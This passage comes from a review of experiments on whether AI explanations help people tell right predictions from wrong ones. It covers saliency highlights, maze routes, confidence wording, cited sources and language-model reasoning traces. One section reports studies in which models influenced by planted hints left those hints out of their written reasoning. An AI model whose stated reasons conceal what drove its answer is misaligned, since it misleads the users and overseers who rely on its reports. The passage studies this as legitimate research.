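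The students were judging the classifier as a whole. Knowing that it relied on snow is valuable for deciding whether to use it at all, but would have been much less useful for judging single predictions. The ten photographs were balanced between the two animals, so the classifier presumably answered "wolf" five times, correctly for four wolves in snow and wrongly for the husky. If the explanations pointed to snow in all five cases, a user who rejected every prediction based on snow would have rejected four right answers and only one wrong one.

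Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on single predictions with simulated users. They marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same without them. This measured how well LIME revealed a dependence on those words, but not whether real people would have noticed it or whether the predictions were right.

Later work has only partly supported the husky result. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested faulty dog-breed classifiers, explanations mostly left people undecided about whether to recommend them. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani studied domain experts and found that misleading explanations can even lead people to trust a biased model.

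### Reviews and law school questions

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than they did with its help. For example, when Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Someone who accepted a random 83% of the AI's answers and reversed the rest would also have scored about 74.6%, so the improvement isn't evidence that people could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

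Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people would gain little by copying the AI. Each participant did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants learned the right answer after each decision and earned more the more accurate they were, with extra payments on the reviews for scoring above 90% or 95%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group.

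One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw explanations, which took several forms:

- For reviews, highlights marked the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. Some came from LIME, and one of the researchers chose others by hand.
- For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.
- Some groups also saw the case for the AI's second choice, either every time or only when its confidence was low.

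On all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

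Explanations hurt people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones more than one would guess from the nearly equal averages. The AI was right about 42 of the beer reviews and wrong about eight. If explanations raised acceptance of right predictions by 2 percentage points, people would gain 42 × 0.02 = 0.84 correct answers. Acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise by 10.5 points to cancel this gain, since 8 × 0.105 = 0.84. So if overall accuracy did not improve, over-reliance must have risen about five times as much, in percentage points, as acceptance of right predictions. The real figures are subject to sampling error, but when the AI is usually right, people can get clearly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones even though their average accuracy stays the same.

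Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious ones.

The explanations for the logic questions were an especially hard test because the researcher wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style as those for right answers. A well-written argument would therefore have been a poor sign that the answer was right. The highlights similarly marked the evidence for the AI's answer even when the rest of the review contradicted it. Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI. In a sample of participants' comments, 17 people mentioned doing this, while 29 said explanations helped them skim the text.

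The version that added the case for the second choice only when confidence was low made people agree with the AI less in those cases. But this did not raise their accuracy significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves and notice the occasional mistake the AI made with high confidence.

### Seeing the whole model

Highlights show only a small part of how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people can see all of it. Across four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same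 predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, a clearer success than Hase and Bansal found with their explanations. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, a rule simple enough to learn. But these people followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its workings followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

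The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In most of the experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the large error less? |
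|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible explanation is that people's estimates were influenced by having to guess the model's prediction first, as they did in the first two experiments. Those who understood the model would have guessed a high price and might then have stuck close to it. But the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so guessing first can't be the whole explanation.

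With the warning, people's estimates were further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the weights made no clear difference. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people, although telling people exactly where to look would probably help whatever the cause. The third experiment suggests a more general remedy, letting people study each case before they see the model. In all four experiments, though, the evidence about large errors comes from only one or two apartments, which the model always priced too high.

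The weights did contain the information needed to find the fault. The researchers chose the odd apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Like the doctors who noticed the asthma rule, they were examining the model to find where it would fail. Participants were pricing one apartment after another, and the weights seem to have made that harder.

### Car prices in 2026

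*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and 102 also saw SHAP feature weights. The AI model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make half of its answers wrong. Participants never learned which answers were wrong.

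After consulting the AI, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times on average, and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. This left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of twelve. People who rated the AI as more transparent switched more often in both directions.

The researchers split the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches into two opposing parts. Among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches (+0.428 together). The net coefficient is +0.173. Explanations might therefore help people examine a prediction while also making them feel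 less need to do so.

This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they only measured people's trust and sense of responsibility, and they did so after the twelve decisions. People may have rated the AI more highly because they had already relied on it. Perceived transparency and trust were also closely correlated (0.77), so their effects are hard to separate.

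The direct comparison between the groups is less striking. The published correlations imply that, over the twelve cars, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches than the others and less than 0.1 more helpful ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that the feature weights helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and only weak evidence that they made people worse at it.

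Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on wrong predictions. Spillner and colleagues' 2025 experiment on student records and Hunsicker and colleagues' 2026 experiment on job applicants also support this finding.

### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that these explanations fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer, which usually doesn't let people check whether the answer is right. If the AI says where Albert Einstein was born, the user can check the answer against a sentence from a trustworthy biography. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

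Mazes are another task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Working out whether a maze has a way out can take a long time, but if the AI draws a route, the user only has to follow it. This check can only confirm that there is a way out, because if the drawn route runs through a wall, another route might still work.

If people could always check, even a poor AI would help. Suppose an AI names the right object in a photograph with a probability *p*, and a person can do so with a probability *h*. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works it out alone. If the person does equally well on photographs that the AI gets wrong,

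final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, which is better than either alone.

Feature weights can still reveal a serious fault, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps with single decisions. An AI often makes mistakes for reasons that seem sensible, so the user sees nothing suspicious. It can also be right for a bad reason, as with the wolves in snow, and a suspicious user may then reject a right answer. Even a user who avoids wrongly rejecting the answer has to solve the problem from scratch.

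Some predictions can't be checked by anyone at the time. Two loan applicants might have identical records, but one repays the loan and the other doesn't. If the AI makes the same prediction for both, no explanation based on those records could show which prediction will turn out right. Fok and Weld therefore think it is unfair to call a user's acceptance of a prediction inappropriate just because the prediction was wrong. They would judge it by whether the AI was more likely than the user to be right, given what the user knew.

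To support their argument, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. It did in five tasks, including trivia questions and mazes, and in all five, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, it also happened when people saw predictions and confidence scores without explanations.

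The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations people could check, when the experiments' results were already public. Their measure of success is also stricter than whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. In many of the 24 cases the AI was far more accurate than the people, so even users who became better at spotting its errors might not have beaten the AI. For example, Fok and Weld count Biran and McKeown's stock price experiment as a failure, although its written explanations helped people judge whether predictions were accurate.

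### Is checking worth the effort?

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that users weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. They can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI, or accept its answer without checking, which takes no effort but sometimes means accepting a wrong answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

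Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the route in its explanation passed through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. On easy mazes, 10 squares wide, seeing the route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, since they could easily find the exit themselves. On hard mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was also higher, so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. The researchers also expected some benefit on medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

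In the second experiment, people got the same routes as written directions ("left, up, right, up…"). They could have checked the AI's answer by tracing the directions, but they over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the routes highlighted, and about as much as people who got no explanation. Both formats described the same routes, so the most likely reason is the extra effort of following written directions.

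In the third experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. However, a program that can detect when a route crosses a wall could withhold the invalid answer instead of showing it. The result does show that what people see can affect whether they accept an AI's answer.

The researchers then paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each right answer on hard mazes, and people over-relied on the AI less when the reward was higher. Experiments with low stakes may therefore exaggerate how often people would accept wrong predictions when the outcome matters to them. A lack of incentive can't explain all the failures, though, because Bansal and colleagues also paid bonuses for accuracy.

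The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and solving it for fewer credits with an explanation added. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore seem to recognise which explanations save them work.

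Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the reviews were so easy to judge that highlights saved little effort, while the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. This is a conjecture, since neither team measured how much effort checking took in those tasks.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a wrong house price can come with sensible feature weights. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

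### How could an experiment separate the two accounts?

The two accounts agree about most existing results. Feature weights for an apartment or a car don't show whether the prediction is right or save much of the work of finding the answer, so both predict little benefit. A highlighted route through a hard maze shows whether the prediction is right and saves much of that work. Fok and Weld also accept that effort matters, and they expect that highlighting 90% of a route would still help because it leaves so little to check.

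If being able to check the AI's answer were enough to reduce over-reliance, written directions should have reduced it, and so should highlighted routes on easy mazes. Neither did, which favours the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that an explanation must also save people effort. The maze experiments can't show whether saving effort is enough by itself, because even the written directions gave people everything they needed to check the answer.

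Fok and Weld suggest a maze puzzle that could help settle this, though they did not run the experiment. The user must say which of three exits has the shortest route. The AI recommends an exit and highlights the route to it. The user can see that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest, so Fok and Weld predict that highlighting it will not help people do better than both they and the AI would alone. They expect that highlighting the shortest route to each of the three exits would help people do so.

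A single route still saves the user some work, because they have only two more to find. If people who saw it caught more wrong answers than people who saw no route, an explanation could help without showing whether the answer is right, and Fok and Weld's requirement would be too strict. Researchers could give another group written directions to all three exits, which would let people compare the routes but take effort to follow. If higher pay made those people catch more errors than equally well-paid people without directions, effort would have been the obstacle. With the single route, people might search the rest of the maze if they were paid more, but they still couldn't tell from the route alone whether the AI was right.

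## What can a language model's written reasons tell users about its answer?

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, whereas feature weights and heat maps have to be built into a system. The models write as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, and will even argue for both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a paragraph of reasons each time.

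Such text may still help readers judge an answer, for instance if it contains a contradiction or a claim they can check.

### How confident are readers, and how confident is the model?

A language model calculates a probability for each word or symbol it could write next. Researchers can use these probabilities, which users normally don't see, to measure the model's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with the confidence of people who read its explanations.

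GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. To measure each model's confidence, the researchers scaled its probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to 1. If a model chose C with a probability of 0.46, its confidence was 46%. GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

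In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues sorted these estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of [share of answers in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|]

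Suppose a reader gives 60 answers an 80% chance of being right and another 40 answers a 50% chance. If 36 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, the accuracy is 60% in the first group and 50% in the second. The calibration error is the average gap between the reader's estimates and the accuracy, weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated reader would score zero.

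The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes a second experiment's results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
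| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities were a much better guide, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

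On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who had a realistic idea of its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The first experiment also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the overestimates.

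### Longer reasons and more honest wording

In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. The models wrote this in a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

The 179 participants gave much lower estimates when the model expressed doubt. They were more confident after long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones, and least confident after a single sentence. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

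Both figures are low partly because the models expressed each level of certainty about every kind of answer, whatever their actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in the same data where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations if its confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ones if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones if it was higher. Readers' estimates in these cases were better on both measures for all three models.

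No participant used a system with matched wording throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the data they analysed, which makes the improvement look larger than it would probably be with new readers. But when they averaged the GPT-3.5 results over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. They found similar improvements in another experiment, where the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain.

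The improvement seems to come from the model's confidence, which the wording put into everyday language, and not from the reasons themselves. It also didn't help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they could better recognise a doubtful answer but rarely knew a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

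### Explanations, sources and contradictions

To test explanations and links to sources separately, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI assistant gave them answers that the researchers had prepared, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to websites, both or neither.

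| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discrimination was negative without sources because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants found the wrong answers more plausible.

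Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was about 6 points larger for right answers, so participants became better at distinguishing the two, but Kim and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. Participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer did not indicate whether the answer was right. The ratings averaged 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Yet when Theta was right, an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%, and the drop was almost as large when Theta was wrong.

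Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, which is surprising because people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful participants were more likely to open links.

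The links were all real and mostly led to accurate information. Some participants said that just seeing them made an answer seem more credible, so fake or irrelevant links might well increase over-reliance.

Which display produces the most right answers depends on how accurate the assistant is. If a share *p* of its answers are right,

final accuracy = *p* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

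At Theta's accuracy of 50%, sources alone gave slightly better results than sources with an explanation (52.6% versus 51.5%). If people accepted answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right 90% of the time, sources alone would give 69.2% and the combination 74.2%. The combination would do better once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. People would probably change how often they accept answers as they got to know the assistant, but the calculation shows that a design that catches more errors can still produce fewer right answers overall.

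Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

In this experiment, only explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. But most explanations for wrong answers had none, and about seven in ten people accepted the answer even when the explanation contradicted it. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, which arose on three questions that may have been easier than the others.

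### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

The experiments by Steyvers and by Kim used post-hoc explanations. Palod and colleagues, whose participants judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, also tested reasoning traces. They divided 125 people into five groups of 25. All of them saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and each group saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
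- the answer with its full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

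| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's figures do not support this contrast. Full traces barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers, and they raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points. People who saw full traces judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same rate as people who saw two-sided explanations.

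People who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Summaries had the same effect by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations had it. Only one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

The paper also reports a measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust. One-sided explanations did lead people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers even more.

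The groups were also too small to support many firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points with two-sided explanations, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 7. Discrimination improved from 6.2 to 20.8 points, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 34 points. The clearest result is that acceptance of right answers was higher with full traces, with a plausible increase of about 2 to 28 points.

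Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the judgments as independent, although each person made eight and half of the problems were the same for everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 54.2% to 46.9%, each group would need about 730 judgments of wrong answers, or about 180 people instead of 25. The experiment can rule out very large effects, but it can't show whether two-sided explanations are better than traces, or whether either is better than no explanation.

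The paper divides these small groups further by how well people thought they could solve each problem. It concludes that two-sided explanations helped most when people were not confident they could solve it. But when people said they couldn't solve it at all, full traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations, with higher accuracy (58.9% versus 56.7%) and less false trust (43.9% versus 45.9%).

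People who found a full trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% for those who didn't. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. A convincing trace may also have persuaded some people to accept the answer.

Whether arguments for and against an answer help readers depends on the quality of the objections. In an example from the paper, the case against a correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't show that the solution contained any of them. Readers could use these arguments to tell right answers from wrong ones only if the objections to wrong answers were more specific.

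An earlier experiment on checking factual claims, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also tried explanations that argued both sides. People who read one-sided or two-sided explanations were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. With every kind of help, people were still too confident when they were wrong, and their confidence in those cases averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each group had only 16 people.

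### What if the evidence is on the screen?

Most of Kim's participants never left the page to look at a source. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could click a button to open two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A third group saw the verdict, the AI's certainty, and an explanation of why it was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. For each of eight claims, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

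About two thirds of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to change the task to make them pay attention to it.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This difference of about 38 points is much larger than in the experiments by Kim and by Palod, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. All participants could also read the documents, so the experiment can't isolate the documents' effect.

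The explanations made little difference to discrimination, which was 37 points without an explanation, 37 with an explanation of the verdict and 39 with an explanation of the AI's certainty. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence. However, people who saw explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 points more often than people who saw none. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 12 points. The increase in Kim's experiment was less than 5 points, so Warren and colleagues could easily have missed a similar effect.

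Explanations also partly replaced reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. Skipping the documents saves time if the explanation represents them accurately, but people who skip them can't notice when it doesn't. Some participants used both, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

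Participants didn't know where the documents came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Evidence can therefore persuade people through its appearance as well as its content.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more at stake: 23 experienced players who competed in quiz tournaments in nine teams, working with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose the answer that counted. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

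The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best signs of a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams responded more to superficial features, such as quotations and words repeated from the question. Only one feature, tying the answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues.

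This kind of explanation suits questions with several clues, because players can immediately check whether each clue fits the answer. But the researchers only observed the explanations the systems produced, and a system that cites the right clues may also be more likely to give an answer the players recognise. Another language model judged understanding and coherence. If it knew the right answers, these features would look more useful than they are to a person who doesn't know them.

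Teams also rarely cited explanations as the reason for a decision. In recordings of the games, they cited agreement between AI systems for 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and explanations for only 4.4%. Gor and colleagues recommend explanations that point to evidence, which is sensible for questions like these, but they haven't tested whether such explanations improve a team's decisions.

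### Do reasoning traces describe how the model reached its answer?

A wrong step in a model's written reasoning is a reason to doubt its answer, even if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. But many people take written reasons as an account of the model's thinking. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine interpreted its explanations this way, at least to some extent. Some were convinced by the step-by-step format of its answers to maths questions.

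In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations reflect how it reaches its answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks.

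Those models wrote out steps only when asked. Developers have since trained models to reason before answering, and Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the model should have mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

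These percentages don't measure how often traces are unfaithful in ordinary use. The researchers planted hints so that they would know what had influenced the answer, and a model may be less likely to leave out calculation steps that it needs to reach an answer. But the results do show that readers can't rule out an influence on the answer just because the trace doesn't mention it. For example, a model may have used a loan applicant's age even if its trace never mentions it.

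Training may also make written reasons misleading. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between responses, and Steyvers and colleagues note that people prefer long, detailed explanations. They suggest that this training may make explanations more convincing than the models' confidence justifies. Palod and colleagues suspect that it leads to one-sided explanations. These would be examples of the problem Lipton warned about, in which developers optimise explanations to satisfy people. Neither team tested the idea, and the same training may make a model more accurate, because people who can recognise right answers will prefer them.

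The risk is greatest when people can see a flaw in an explanation but can't tell whether the answer is right. Suppose they consistently prefer explanations that don't contradict themselves, and a developer trains the model on these preferences. The model might then stop pairing the claim that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with population figures that contradict it, but still give the wrong answer. If people reacted as they did in Kim's experiment, they would accept that answer about 83% of the time instead of 70%.

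## Do experts use explanations better than lay people?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online workers who knew little about the task. An expert has more knowledge to check an explanation against. If the explanation beside a photograph of a mole mentions an irregular border, a dermatologist can judge whether the border is irregular, while a patient may see irregularity because the text mentioned it. Medicine is a good place to look for a difference because researchers have tested both doctors and lay people with AI diagnoses that come with explanations.

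### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran an experiment with each group, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. In the first, 623 lay people read a short guide to the signs of melanoma and then judged 12 photographs each. They had to decide whether each one showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12, or 83.3%. Each person saw its predictions in one of four displays:

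- the prediction and a confidence score
- a heat map over the photograph
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a short list of reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. Its explanations were therefore post hoc and supported only the diagnosis it was given.

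With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong gave the AI's answer. Written reasons therefore raised agreement with right predictions by 13.4 points and with wrong ones by 21.1. This shrank the gap between the two agreement rates by 7.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the prediction alone. People who read reasons moved further towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and became no better at telling which predictions to accept.

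Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written reasons significantly widened the gap between people's accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. The reasons did not significantly change accuracy in either case taken separately.

One of the AI's errors shows how an accurate explanation can mislead. The AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and the mole may well have looked uneven. Lay readers had just learned to look for this sign and had no way of knowing that some harmless moles are also asymmetric.

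Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from similar photographs, and 11 more than from heat maps. Fluent writing still persuaded them when the argument was weak. These results show what people do with a prediction, whereas Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment collected only ratings.

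### When would written reasons stop paying?

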